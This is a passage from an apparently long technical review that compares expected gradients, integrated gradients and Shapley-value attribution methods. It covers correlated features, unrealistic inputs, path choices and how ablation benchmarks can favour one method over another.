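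### Digits and house prices

On real data the two methods were much closer. Hentschel trained a small network on 1,257 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and computed attributions for 540 others, of which the network classified 98.1% correctly. Averaged over the test images, the sizes of the pixels' attributions under the two methods had a correlation of 0.989, compared with only 0.754 between canonical integrated gradients and integrated gradients with a black reference. The variance advantage almost disappeared, with a median ratio of 1.08, down from 3.83. The weights were fairly spread out, equivalent to about 341 equally weighted images.

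The choice mattered more for single images. The two methods agreed on the most important pixel in only about 55% of the images, and they shared about four of the top five. Integrated gradients with the mean image as its reference agreed with Hentschel's method on the top pixel slightly more often, in 59% of the images. So on this dataset, expected gradients was no closer to the neutral comparison than integrated gradients with a single reference, which takes much less computation.

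The second dataset covers 2,930 house sales in Ames, Iowa. Hentschel trained a network on half of them to predict the logarithm of the price, and it explained 78.5% of the variance in the other half. The correlation between the two methods' average attribution sizes was 0.996. Even so, Hentschel reports that switching between reasonable references changed the most important feature for roughly 17% to 20% of the houses.

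In the house-price model, the correction to exact neutrality changed the total to explain by only 0.012, or about 1.2% of a house's price. The mean log price was 12.014, while the 1,000 references for expected gradients had a mean prediction of 12.002. The gap would be larger for a model whose predictions were too low or too high on average.

Hentschel reports a large gain in speed. Explaining 1,000 houses took 18.7 seconds with expected gradients and 1.5 seconds with canonical integrated gradients. But expected gradients used 1,000 references, and canonical integrated gradients used only 123, after the program had dropped those with little weight. With all 1,465 training examples, canonical integrated gradients took 17.6 seconds. A fair test would also give expected gradients 123 random references, and the paper doesn't include one. On the digits, where the variance ratio was 1.08, expected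 gradients would need only about 8% more references for the same precision.

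## Correlated features, unrealistic inputs and the link to Shapley values

All the weighting schemes keep the straight line from reference to input. The Shapley value, which the SHAP library is named after, instead switches each feature from its reference value to its actual value in a single step. SHAP's documentation nevertheless describes expected gradients as integrated gradients adapted to "approximate SHAP values". The accuracy of the approximation depends on the shape of the model and on how strongly the features are correlated.

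### Jumps and small steps

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 for dividing the earnings of a group among its members. To apply it to a model with one reference, switch the features to their actual values one at a time and record how much the output changes at each switch. The changes depend on the order, so a feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. For d features, with N as the set of all of them, this is

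$$\phi_i(x,x') = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\Big[F\big(x_{S\cup i},\,x'_{\text{rest}}\big) - F\big(x_S,\,x'_{\text{rest}}\big)\Big]$$

S is the set of features switched before feature i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before i.

In the earlier product model, f = x₁x₂, with the input (2, 0) and the reference (1, 3), switching x₁ first raises the output from 3 to 6, and switching x₂ then lowers it to 0. In the other order, x₂ lowers the output from 3 to 0 and x₁ changes nothing. The average changes over the two orders are 1.5 for x₁ and −4.5 for x₂, the same values integrated gradients gave.

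The exact calculation needs the output for every combination of switched and unswitched features, about a million for 20 features. Sampling random orders takes less computation but is still slow on images. Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026), in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, timed one random order on a ResNet50 image network at 696 seconds, against 0.02 seconds for one gradient at a random interpolation point. A gradient-based approximation would therefore be very useful if it were accurate.

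Integrated gradients corresponds to the Aumann-Shapley value, which Aumann and Shapley published in 1974 for quantities that vary continuously. Sundararajan and Najmi explain the connection by cutting each feature's change into m equal steps and treating every step as a separate feature. The Shapley value then averages over all orders of these steps. As m grows, a typical order moves all the features forward at nearly the same rate, and for a smooth model the result approaches integrated gradients.

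The number of steps changes the attributions for f = x₁²x₂, with the reference (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). With one step per feature, whichever feature switches second gets the whole change of 1, so averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 1/2 each. Two steps per feature give x₁ a share of 0.583, and ten give it 0.65. In the limit of many steps, both features equal α along the line, so the slope for x₁ is 2x₁x₂ = 2α² and the slope for x₂ is x₁² = α². Integrating these slopes from 0 to 1 gives 2/3 for x₁ and 1/3 for x₂.

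### When expected gradients gives Shapley values

Expected gradients equal the average of the one-reference Shapley values over D if the model is linear in each feature separately, meaning that its graph is a straight line when one feature varies and the others stay fixed. The product model meets this condition, although it is not linear as a whole.

To see why, we can write the change in output as a sum of terms, each a constant times the product of the changes in some group of features. For a group of three features, a term might be 5(x₁ − x′₁)(x₂ − x′₂)(x₃ − x′₃). Under the Shapley value, this term stays at zero until the last of the three features switches. Each feature is last in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the term. Along the straight line, the three changes grow in proportion and play interchangeable roles in the product, so integrated gradients also gives each feature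 a third.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can divide a product of features differently when one of the features is squared. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, show that integrated gradients divides a term in proportion to the exponents, while the Shapley value divides it equally among the features involved. Their framework requires only that each term be divided entirely among the features in it. Both methods do this, so the framework gives no reason to prefer either.

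Linearity in each feature is sufficient for the methods to agree, but not necessary. They also agree for any sum of functions of single features, even nonlinear ones, because the features then share no terms. In the hiring example, the model multiplied sex by lifting ability, which is linear in each feature. This explains why expected gradients and KernelSHAP gave the same values there.

Deep networks generally don't meet this condition. The two methods disagree even on min(x₁, x₂), which a network can compute with one ReLU unit (a unit that replaces negative values with zero). For the input (1, 3) and the reference (0, 0), integrated gradients attributes the whole output to x₁, as before. The Shapley value gives each feature 0.5, because the output stays at 0 until both features have switched from their reference values to their input values. Sundararajan and Najmi use a similar example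 with the input (5, 1), but print Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, although their own definition gives 0.5 for each feature.

The two methods can also disagree only mildly. For (x₁ + x₂)³ with the same input and reference, Sundararajan and Najmi find attributions of 180 and 36 with integrated gradients and 170 and 46 with the Shapley value. They consider the integrated gradients result slightly more principled because its attributions are in the same 5:1 ratio as the feature values.

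The gap between integrated gradients and Shapley values was large on an actual image network. Schut and colleagues took 40 images from Fashion MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, and estimated the Shapley values from 10,000 random orders. They measured the squared error of other maps on a scale where a map of zeros scores 1. Integrated gradients, estimated from random interpolation points, stayed above 1.1, so it estimated the Shapley values less accurately than a map of zeros. When they moved the pixels in eight random groups, one group after another, the error fell almost to zero.

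This experiment used a single reference per image, and averaging over training images might increase or decrease the error. Still, the result is a good reason not to read SHAP's word "approximate" as a claim about accuracy. On image networks, it is safer to interpret expected gradients as an average over lines than as an estimate of Shapley values.

### Two ways to treat a missing feature

The term "SHAP value" is ambiguous. The 2017 paper that introduced SHAP defined the value of a set of known features as the model's average output given those features, but there are two ways to fill in the unknown ones.

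The independent treatment draws the missing features from D without regard to the known ones. Many papers call this interventional. The conditional treatment draws them only from cases that match the known features. For a set S of known features, the two averages are

$$v_{\text{ind}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}\big[F(x_S,\,x'_{\text{rest}})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim D}\big[F(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

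If a patient's age is known to be 80 and blood pressure is missing, the independent treatment uses the blood pressures of patients of all ages, while the conditional treatment uses only those of 80-year-olds. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that the two treatments agree when features are independent but otherwise generally lead to different Shapley values.

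Averaging one-reference Shapley values over D gives the independent version, so that is the version expected gradients can match. The missing features still come from the same reference and keep their correlations with each other. Sundararajan and Najmi show that drawing each missing feature separately gives a third result. If half the references are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1), the product x₁x₂ averages 0.5 over the references, but 0.25 when the features are drawn separately. For the input (1, 1), separate draws therefore make the attributions sum to 0.75 instead of 0.5.

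The two treatments differ most when one feature copies another. Suppose a dataset records each patient's weight in kilograms as x₁ and in pounds as x₂. After standardisation, the two columns are identical, with mean 0. The model is f = x₁, and the patient being explained is one standard deviation above the mean, so the input is (1, 1).

Expected gradients gives x₁ an attribution of 1 and x₂ an attribution of 0, because the slope for x₂ is zero everywhere. Under the conditional treatment, knowing either weight reveals the other. Whichever feature comes first therefore raises the average output from 0 to 1, and each gets 0.5.

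The model could have used the two columns in many other ways and made the same predictions for every real patient:

| Model | Expected gradients, x₁ | Expected gradients, x₂ | Conditional Shapley, x₁ | Conditional Shapley, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10x₁ − 9x₂ | 10 | −9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No amount of data from real patients can distinguish these models, so the split that expected gradients reports depends on which of them training happened to produce.

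The conditional treatment moves less credit between features when their correlation is weaker. For example, suppose a linear model has coefficients of 2 and 3, and its two features are normally distributed with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. If both features are one unit above their means, their conditional Shapley values are 2.25 and 2.75. Expected gradients gives 2 and 3 at any correlation.

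### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right way to handle correlated features depends on the application. Attributions that are true to the model describe how its output responds to its inputs, while attributions that are true to the data also reflect how the features vary together. Three of the paper's four authors also co-invented expected gradients.

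Their case for the model uses loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features with both kinds of Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of the top features with their means. The predicted risk fell far more when they used the independent ranking. This result is nearly guaranteed because the model's log odds are linear, so a feature's independent attribution equals the change in log odds from setting that feature to its mean. The test also allows an applicant to change one feature without changing the features correlated with it.

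They took gene activity data from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes. They then trained a Lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, and ranked the genes by average attribution size. The conditional ranking included more of the 40 genes at every cutoff. A biologist here doesn't care which of several equivalent models training produced, and would rather test a whole group of correlated genes than miss the right one.

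Chen and colleagues also note that Elastic Net, a related model, spreads its coefficients over correlated features, which can itself share some of the credit among them. Someone who wants credit shared this way can therefore change the model and still treat the features as independent.

Crediting features that a model doesn't use can help or mislead an auditor. Chen and colleagues trained a linear mortality model on age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using health survey data from 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, but it got credit once they included it in the conditional calculation. They suggest that such credit could show when a model relies on a sensitive feature indirectly. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor could conclude that a model uses a feature that its developers had correctly removed. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance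 measures* describes this disagreement over indirect influence without finding either treatment satisfactory.

The conditional treatment also has a serious practical problem when every measurement in a dataset is unique to one patient. Fixing any single feature then leaves only the patient being explained, so the first feature in each order gets the whole difference between that patient's prediction and the mean prediction. Averaging over the orders gives all features equal attributions, regardless of the model.

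Sundararajan and Najmi found a related problem in data on 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used only three of the ten features, but the other seven also got conditional attributions. Adding a tiny amount of noise would have made all ten attributions identical. Treating similar values as matches reduces the problem, but the attributions then depend on how similar the values must be. Chen and colleagues avoid matching by assuming that the features are normally distributed. With either approach, the explanation also needs a model of the data, which can be wrong.

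Sundararajan and Najmi list nine ways in which researchers had used Shapley values or their continuous extension to explain models. They conclude that this variety makes the often-cited proof of uniqueness "meaningless". The proof assumes a definition of what it means for a feature to be absent, and the methods define this differently. The results of one variant, Deep SHAP, also depend on how the network is built, because it works through the network layer by layer. For the function x₁x₂x₃, with a reference of zeros and an input of ones, Deep SHAP gives the features shares of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first. Expected gradients gives each feature 1/3.

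Treating features as independent is the better choice for checking what a trained model responds to, and expected gradients does this. It is a poor guide to which of several correlated measurements matters in the world. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) combines the two aims by dividing the Shapley value so that users can see both the model and the dependencies between features.

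### Blends of two real inputs

Treating features as independent also puts unrealistic inputs into the model. The Shapley version combines values from different data points, such as an 80-year-old's age with a child's height. Aas, Jullum and Loeland (2021) warn that such inputs can make explanations very misleading when features are correlated.

Expected gradients has a different version of the problem. Its references are real training examples, but the points between the reference and the input are blends of the two, which can be less realistic than the points on a path from a black reference. For example, the midpoint between a photograph of a dog and one of a lorry looks like a double exposure, while the midpoint between a black image and the photograph of the dog is a dimmer photograph of the dog.

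A straight line between the reference and the input preserves linear relationships between features. If weight in pounds is 2.2 times weight in kilograms in both the input and the reference, it is also 2.2 times at every point between them. The mixed inputs used to compute Shapley values break this relationship when they take one weight from the input and the other from the reference.

Blending an input with a reference generally breaks nonlinear relationships between features. Suppose the patient is 1.60 m tall and weighs 51.2 kg, for a BMI of 20, and the reference is 2.00 m and 120 kg, for a BMI of 30. The midpoint has a height of 1.80 m, a weight of 85.6 kg and a BMI of 25, but a person of that height and weight has a BMI of 26.4.

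Blends can change the attributions completely. Take two yes/no features, coded 1 and 0, and the model

$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + 6\,x_1(1-x_1)\,x_2$$

For every possible input, x₁(1 − x₁) is zero and the output is x₁, so x₂ never affects a real prediction. When x₁ is between 0 and 1, however, the second term can be nonzero. Integrated gradients from the reference (0, 0) to the input (1, 1) attributes the full output change of 1 to x₂ and none of it to x₁.

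Averaging over references reduces the error but doesn't remove it. If all four combinations are equally common in D, expected gradients gives each feature 0.25. The Shapley value, which never evaluates the model at fractional inputs, gives x₁ 0.5 and x₂ 0. This model is contrived, but training on zeros and ones doesn't rule out such behaviour between those values. Checking completeness can't reveal it either, since both pairs of attributions correctly sum to 0.5.

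*Rational Shapley Values* defends using impossible inputs, such as "teenage grandmothers", when the aim is to reproduce a model's decision boundary. On this view, such inputs do no harm, and regulators may even want to know how a deployed model treats cases outside its training data. This is a good argument for inputs that someone could actually submit, but a weaker one for a value halfway between "yes" and "no" on a form that accepts only those two answers.

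A second reply is that the alternatives are no more realistic. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the dimmed photographs produced with a black reference are less strange than the Shapley value's mixtures of black and original pixels. This argument is weaker when the reference is a real photograph, because both methods then mix two photographs. Expected gradients fades one into the other, while the Shapley value combines pixels cut from each. For tabular data, the better choice depends on the features. Straight-line paths suit linear relationships, and jumps suit yes/no features that vary independently.

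### Changing the path

One can also keep the references and replace the straight line. Guided Integrated Gradients, which Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, introduced in 2021, chooses its path as it goes:

1. Start at the reference and compute the gradient.
2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their values in the input, find the 10% with the smallest absolute slopes.
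3. Move only those pixels towards the input.
4. Repeat until every pixel matches the input, adding up slope times change along the way.

The path is meant to avoid steep regions that add noise to the map. It isn't designed to stay close to real images, and can move further from them than a straight line does. Kapishnikov and colleagues therefore also tested a version that has to return to the straight line at fixed points, called anchors, to make very unusual inputs less likely.

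They scored each map by how well it separated the pixels of the annotated region from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Images | Reference | Integrated gradients | Guided, no anchors | Guided, 20 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Black | 0.655 | 0.712 | 0.696 |
| ImageNet | Two random | 0.689 | 0.722 | 0.704 |
| Open Images | Black | 0.557 | 0.630 | 0.624 |
| Open Images | Two random | 0.600 | 0.607 | 0.617 |
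| Retina scans | Black | 0.833 | 0.619 | 0.863 |
| Retina scans | Two random | 0.791 | 0.510 | 0.792 |

The gains are smaller with two random references, the closest setting here to expected gradients, and they disappear on the retina scans. Without anchors, the guided path did much worse than the straight line on those scans, which suggests that straying far from the straight line can make the attributions much worse. However, there are only 165 scans, and this score, like the overlap score for weighted references, doesn't measure whether the network used the annotated pixels.

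Newer results are also mixed. Schut and colleagues compared deletion scores, where lower is better, on about 1,000 images for each of three networks. The published version of Guided Integrated Gradients did worse than integrated gradients on the Fashion MNIST network (0.341 against 0.216) and ResNet50 (0.102 against 0.060), but better on a vision transformer (0.071 against 0.118). The version in its inventors' software library, which limits the path differently, did slightly better than integrated gradients on all three.

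Schut and colleagues' own method, which moves random groups of pixels in turn, had the lowest mean score on all three networks, at 0.057, 0.014 and 0.023. Its lead on the vision transformer was tiny, since Guided Integrated Gradients as published scored 0.024 when combined with SmoothGrad. It also builds the same kind of patchwork as the deletion test, with the same all-zero reference. When they computed its maps with a black reference but replaced deleted pixels with white on ResNet50, it scored 0.183, worse than the 0.080 for integrated gradients. Part of its advantage therefore comes from how closely it matches the test.

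A more direct way to avoid blends is to follow the data manifold, the region of input space where realistic inputs lie. Sarpong and Commey include paths defined by a generative model among the alternatives to the straight line. Such a model can turn a short code into a realistic image. In one design, a program finds the codes for the reference and the input, moves in a straight line between the codes, and generates an image at each step. If γ(α) is the image at fraction α of the way, the attribution is

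$$A_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

If the generator is good enough, a dog would then change gradually into a lorry through images that look real. The attributions also depend on the generator. If it reproduces the dog only roughly, the attributions sum to the difference between the predictions for the two generated images, not the originals.

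Schut and colleagues suggest that generative models could also fill in missing pixels conditionally on the visible ones. They leave this for future work and note that it could give credit to pixels the network never uses.

Even a path that stays exactly on the manifold doesn't determine how to divide credit between correlated features. In the example with two weights, the straight line passes only through possible patients, yet the model 10x₁ − 9x₂ still gets attributions of 10 and −9. The path determines where the program measures the slopes, but each slope describes the effect of changing the weight in kilograms or pounds while the other stays fixed, which can't happen to a real patient.

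## Accuracy and stability compared with integrated gradients

Expected gradients and integrated gradients often give different attributions for the same prediction, and nobody knows the correct ones, so researchers test both methods indirectly. Sarpong and Commey point out that debugging a model, satisfying a regulator and making a scientific discovery call for different criteria, so the right test depends on the purpose.

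### Testing without a known right answer

Most comparisons use an ablation test, which ranks the features by their attributions, replaces the highest-ranked ones with values that should carry no information, such as their means, and measures how much the model's output changes. A large change suggests that the model relies on those features. Some versions replace the lowest-ranked features instead, and the output should then change little if the ranking is good.

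Testers can also generate data from a known formula, so that they know which features determine the label. But a model trained on that data can use other features, such as weight in pounds when the formula uses weight in kilograms. An attribution method that credits pounds then describes the model correctly, even though pounds do not appear in the formula. *XAI-Units* (2025) therefore argues that known answers from synthetic data are trustworthy only for handcrafted models, whose workings the tester sets in advance. Such models tend to be much simpler than the networks people want to explain.

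Testers can also remove the top-ranked features and measure how much the model's accuracy on the true labels falls. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, object that this shifts the explanation from the model to the data. If a model has learned to rely on a misleading feature, removing that feature can improve its accuracy, even though a good attribution method should rank it first.

### The original benchmark

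Erion and colleagues ran 18 ablation tests on the synthetic dataset from their convergence check. The dataset has 60 partly correlated features and a linear label, and they used 900 samples for training and 100 for testing.

The 18 tests are the combinations of three choices, and a higher score is better in every test. The program either removes the top-ranked features or keeps them and removes the rest. It ranks features by their positive, negative or absolute attributions. It fills in the removed features with the mean, with values resampled from the data, or with estimates based on the remaining features. The "remove positive" score, for example, is the average change in output when the program replaces the features with the largest positive attributions. The "remove absolute" score is the increase in the model's error instead.

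| Test | Mean (expected / integrated) | Resampled (expected / integrated) | Estimated (expected / integrated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep positive | 3.731 / 3.667 | 3.800 / 3.736 | 3.973 / 3.920 |
| Keep negative | 3.615 / 3.543 | 3.551 / 3.476 | 3.873 / 3.808 |
| Keep absolute | 0.906 / 0.905 | 0.903 / 0.899 | 0.919 / 0.920 |
| Remove positive | 3.612 / 3.539 | 3.575 / 3.503 | 3.525 / 3.365 |
| Remove negative | 3.759 / 3.687 | 3.830 / 3.754 | 3.683 / 3.543 |
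| Remove absolute | 0.897 / 0.872 | 0.885 / 0.859 | 0.880 / 0.822 |

Expected gradients scored better than integrated gradients on 17 of the 18 tests and 0.001 worse on the other. The main text of the 2021 version gives only the three removal scores with mean replacement, where the margins are 2% to 3%. Across all 18 tests, the margins range from −0.1% to 7%.

Erion and colleagues call the advantage significant, with P = 7.2 × 10⁻⁵. This is the probability of getting at least 17 heads in 18 tosses of a fair coin:

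$$P = \frac{\binom{18}{17}+\binom{18}{18}}{2^{18}} = \frac{19}{262{,}144} \approx 7.2\times10^{-5}$$

The calculation assumes 18 independent tosses, but the tests share the same model and data. The "keep" and "remove" versions also use the same ranking, starting from opposite ends. A method that ranks the features slightly better on this model will therefore tend to win nearly all the tests. If the three ways of filling in features always produced the same winner, there would be only six tosses, and the probability of winning all six would be 1/64, or about 1.6%. If all 18 tests always agreed, there would be one toss, and the probability would be 50%. A better experiment would train models on many datasets and count each dataset once.

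Erion and colleagues also tried a second dataset, with 60 independent features and again a linear label. They report that expected gradients was best on all 18 tests, although two of the scores are tied to three decimal places. The largest margin was 2.4%. This is useful confirmation, but it is only one more trial on very similar data.

The paper doesn't state which reference integrated gradients used in this benchmark. The features have a mean of zero, so a vector of zeros would have been the average input. In a linear model, integrated gradients with the average input as its reference gives the same attributions as expected gradients, and a network that has learned a linear label should be nearly linear. A randomly chosen training example would have produced a much worse ranking. The small margins therefore suggest that integrated gradients used a reference close to the average, which is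 about the best single reference for this data. If so, the benchmark is weak evidence of how the methods compare on images, where the usual reference is black.

Erion and colleagues attribute the advantage to averaging, which they think makes the method more robust to different ways of filling in missing features. The scores only partly support this. Of the ways of filling in features, estimated values gave the largest lead, 4% to 7%, when the program removed the top features, but the smallest lead when it kept them.

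The benchmark separates both methods from the plain gradient much more clearly. On "remove positive", the gradient scored 0.035, against −0.053 for a random ranking. In a linear model the gradient is the coefficient, which is the same whether a feature's value is above or below average, so it doesn't show whether the feature raised or lowered this prediction. The gradient did better on "remove absolute", scoring 0.729 against 0.400 for a random ranking, because the sign doesn't matter there.

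### Removing pixels from photographs

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compared references on 1,000 photographs that Inception V4, a network with over 80% accuracy on ImageNet, had classified correctly. For each kind of reference, the test ranked pixels by attributions computed from 500 samples, then replaced more and more of the top-ranked pixels with either the mean or a blurred copy. A faster drop in the network's score for the correct class indicated a better ranking.

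References drawn from the training data and from uniform noise beat most of the others. A blurred reference did as well as these two when the program replaced pixels by blurring them. The training-data result is encouraging for expected gradients, especially because the method has more sampling error with 500 samples than integrated gradients has with a single reference.

Removing single pixels may take away little information, though, because the neighbouring pixels still reveal roughly what was there. The article therefore also includes a test that removes a whole box around the centre of mass of each map. All the references did about equally well on this test, and only slightly better than a map of random noise. This tie reflects how photographs are composed more than how the attribution methods differ, because photographers usually put the object near the middle, and the centre of mass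 of a random map is near the middle too.

### The replacement value can decide the winner

The good score of the blurred reference in the blurring test is an example of a general problem. Ablation tests tend to favour methods whose reference resembles the replacement value. In a linear model this is exact. Replacing feature i with the value r_i lowers the output by

$$w_i\,(x_i - r_i)$$

which is also the integrated gradients attribution against the reference r. Removing features in the order of these attributions therefore lowers the output as fast as possible. If the replacement is the training mean, the best possible order is the one from expected gradients.

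Suppose the model is f = x₁ + x₂, the input is (5, 3) and the training means are 4 and 0. Integrated gradients with a reference of zeros gives attributions of 5 and 3, so it removes x₁ first. Expected gradients gives 1 and 3, so it removes x₂ first. Each method wins the test that uses its own reference value:

| Replacement | Output after removing x₁ | Output after removing x₂ | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
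| Zero | 3 | 5 | Integrated gradients with zeros |
| Training mean | 7 | 5 | Expected gradients |

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove similar results for the deletion test on linear models. When the test replaces features with zero, integrated gradients, gradient times input and two methods that hide parts of the input all get the best possible score. When it adds uniform noise to the features instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal, because the change in output is the coefficient times the noise and doesn't depend on the feature's value.

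Deep networks show the same dependence. Picard and colleagues ranked over 15 attribution methods by deletion score, using a ResNet50 network and more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The ranking changed greatly with the replacement value, so someone could choose the value to favor a particular method.

The ranking from the insertion test was much more stable across 11 replacements. Picard and colleagues think this stability is misleading. The test starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, and on average 80% of its score comes from images unlike anything in the training data. A method can therefore do well by quickly making the image look ordinary again. This also weakens Yang and colleagues' evidence for using references near the input, because those references improved insertion scores but gave almost the same deletion scores as expected gradients.

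None of the tested replacements solves the problem. Those that removed more information also produced stranger images, and the network still confidently predicted some class for most images made entirely of replacement values. A generative model can produce a realistic replacement, but it may restore the evidence that the test removed. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A good attribution map highlights the snow, the test removes it, and the generative model adds snow again. Picard and colleagues instead generate an image for which the network's second-to-last layer is close to zero. This gave a better trade-off, but every network needs its own image.

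The match between reference and replacement may also explain part of the ImageNet result. Replacing pixels with the mean suits references drawn from the training data, because they average to that mean. Uniform noise averages to mid-grey, which is probably close to the mean of photographs too. The article raises the question of whether uniform noise would do even better if the test replaced pixels with noise, and whether training images would if it replaced them with parts of other images.

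Another option, which the article credits to Hooker and colleagues, is to also remove the top features from the training data and retrain the model. Inputs with missing features are then no longer unlike the data the model was trained on. But correlated features can make this test misleading. Suppose a model uses only the first of two nearly identical features, and the attributions correctly credit only that one. When the first feature is removed, the retrained model uses the second instead and performs as well as before, which makes the correct attribution look wrong.

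### References for tabular data

Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, tested six kinds of reference on five tabular datasets with 11 to 561 features. The datasets covered physical activity, card fraud, crime in US communities, spam and reoffending. They ranked the features with four attribution methods, including integrated gradients, then replaced the top-ranked features with random noise and measured the drop in the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that also works when one class is rare.

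On these tabular datasets, uniform noise and the maximum-distance reference often barely beat a random control, although uniform noise had done well on photographs. References based on a sample of training data generally did well, but so did constant values, blurred copies and Gaussian noise. No reference was best everywhere, and on the fraud data all of them did equally well.

Haug and colleagues suggest that attributions improve when the references follow the data distribution more closely. This would favour expected gradients, but their results don't establish it. They standardised the continuous features to a mean of zero, so a vector of zeros was close to the average case. They also suggest that Gaussian noise did well because many natural quantities are normally distributed, but they centred the noise on the input being explained, so it doesn't follow the data distribution. They describe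 their training-data reference as an expectation over a sample, which sounds more like an average input than an average of attributions.

### What two altered versions of MNIST reveal

When tests disagree, trusting the map that looks most sensible is risky. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows why with a version of MNIST in which the brightness of the top left corner encodes the digit. On a scale from 0 to 255, the corner has a brightness of 255 × y/9 for digit y, so it is 85 for a 3 and 255 for a 9.

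A network trained on these images was more than 99% accurate. The article compared two maps for it. The first came from an edge detector with some smoothing, which traces the digit neatly but ignores the network. The second came from expected gradients with training references and highlighted the corner. Removing the corner from the test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on it, though most people would prefer the first map. For a 0, the corner is black, so integrated gradients with a black reference would give it no credit.

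The second altered dataset concerns randomization checks, which compare a trained network's attribution maps with those of an untrained network with random weights. If the maps look alike, the method appears to ignore what the network has learned. Every image in this dataset has noise scattered over it, and the intensity of the noise encodes the digit. The trained network was again more than 99% accurate and the untrained one was no better than chance, yet their expected gradients maps looked the same.

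Expected gradients would fail a randomization check here even though its attributions are correct. The evidence is scattered over the image, so a correct map of the trained network looks like noise, as does a map of the randomized network. The article acknowledges that the example is contrived, and the check can still be informative on ordinary data. But similar maps don't prove that a method is unreliable. The black pixels that dominated the earlier MNIST comparison can also make two maps agree.

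### Benchmarks from 2025

Two benchmarks from 2025 ran expected gradients under its library name, GradientSHAP, and integrated gradients came out ahead in both.

Jang and colleagues compared attribution methods on time series, such as the hospital measurements in MIMIC-III, which their network used to predict patients' deaths. They object to removing many points at once because opposite effects can cancel. If one measurement raises the predicted risk by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, removing both leaves the prediction unchanged, as if neither mattered. Their score, the cumulative prediction difference, removes points one at a time, in order of absolute attribution, and adds up the size of every change:

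$$\mathrm{CPD}(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\lVert F(x_k) - F(x_{k+1}) \big\rVert_1$$

Here x_k is the input without its k highest-ranked points, F gives the probability of each class, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute changes in those probabilities.

The choice of score can change which ranking of attributions looks better. On MIMIC-III, Jang and colleagues ranked points by the same integrated gradients attributions, once with their signs and once by absolute size. When they removed 10% of the points at once, 85.5% of predictions stayed the same with the signed ranking and 97.4% with the absolute one. The signed ranking looked much better on this measure, because removing important points should change predictions. On the cumulative score over 50 points, the absolute ranking did better, with 0.342 against 0.248.

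The following table gives the cumulative scores after removing 10% of the points, where higher is better.

| Dataset | Mean replacement, GradientSHAP | Mean replacement, integrated gradients | Zero replacement, GradientSHAP | Zero replacement, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 0.250 | 0.243 | 0.522 | 0.549 |
| PAM | 0.421 | 0.448 | 0.518 | 0.573 |
| Boiler | 0.752 | 0.759 | 0.747 | 0.752 |
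| Epilepsy | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Wafer | 0.485 | 0.500 | 0.485 | 0.500 |
| Freezer | 0.397 | 0.405 | 0.397 | 0.405 |

Integrated gradients won nine of the twelve comparisons, GradientSHAP won one, and two were ties. Counting wins exaggerates the evidence, as it did in the original benchmark. The Wafer and Freezer results are identical for both replacements, so each counts twice. The gap was larger than either method's standard error only on PAM, a dataset of physical activity recordings. GradientSHAP was ahead on three of the four older scores for MIMIC-III, again by less than the standard errors.

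GradientSHAP outperformed integrated gradients only on MIMIC-III with mean replacement, and replacing the removed points with zeros reversed the order. Integrated gradients usually uses a reference of zeros for time series, so this would be expected if methods score better when their reference matches the replacement values. But a single reversal within the standard errors is only weak support for that explanation.

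Jang and colleagues also used Switch-Feature, a synthetic dataset where they knew which points determined the label. Integrated gradients identified these points somewhat better than expected gradients, with a precision score of 0.918 against 0.892 and a recall score of 0.433 against 0.387. The cumulative score was 0.196 for both methods, so the difference could reflect how well they match the formula behind the labels more than how well they match the model.

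GradientSHAP was more clearly inferior on text. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) explained a RoBERTa language model that measures how strongly a text expresses goals and the ability to reach them. They tested four attribution methods on four datasets of tweets, film reviews and personal stories, and scored the attributions by removing the top-ranked words or keeping only those. GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT were the two worst methods on every dataset.

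The results of this comparison probably reflect the settings more than the methods. Integrated gradients used 300 steps per text, after a search for the best number of steps and the best reference. GradientSHAP used the standard Captum implementation, which makes only 5 draws by default, and took 0.047 seconds per text, against 0.454 for integrated gradients. With so few draws, sampling error alone could ruin a ranking of words. The result is a good reason to avoid Captum's default, but a fair test would use the same number of gradients for both methods and include details of GradientSHAP's references.

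### Stability when the references change

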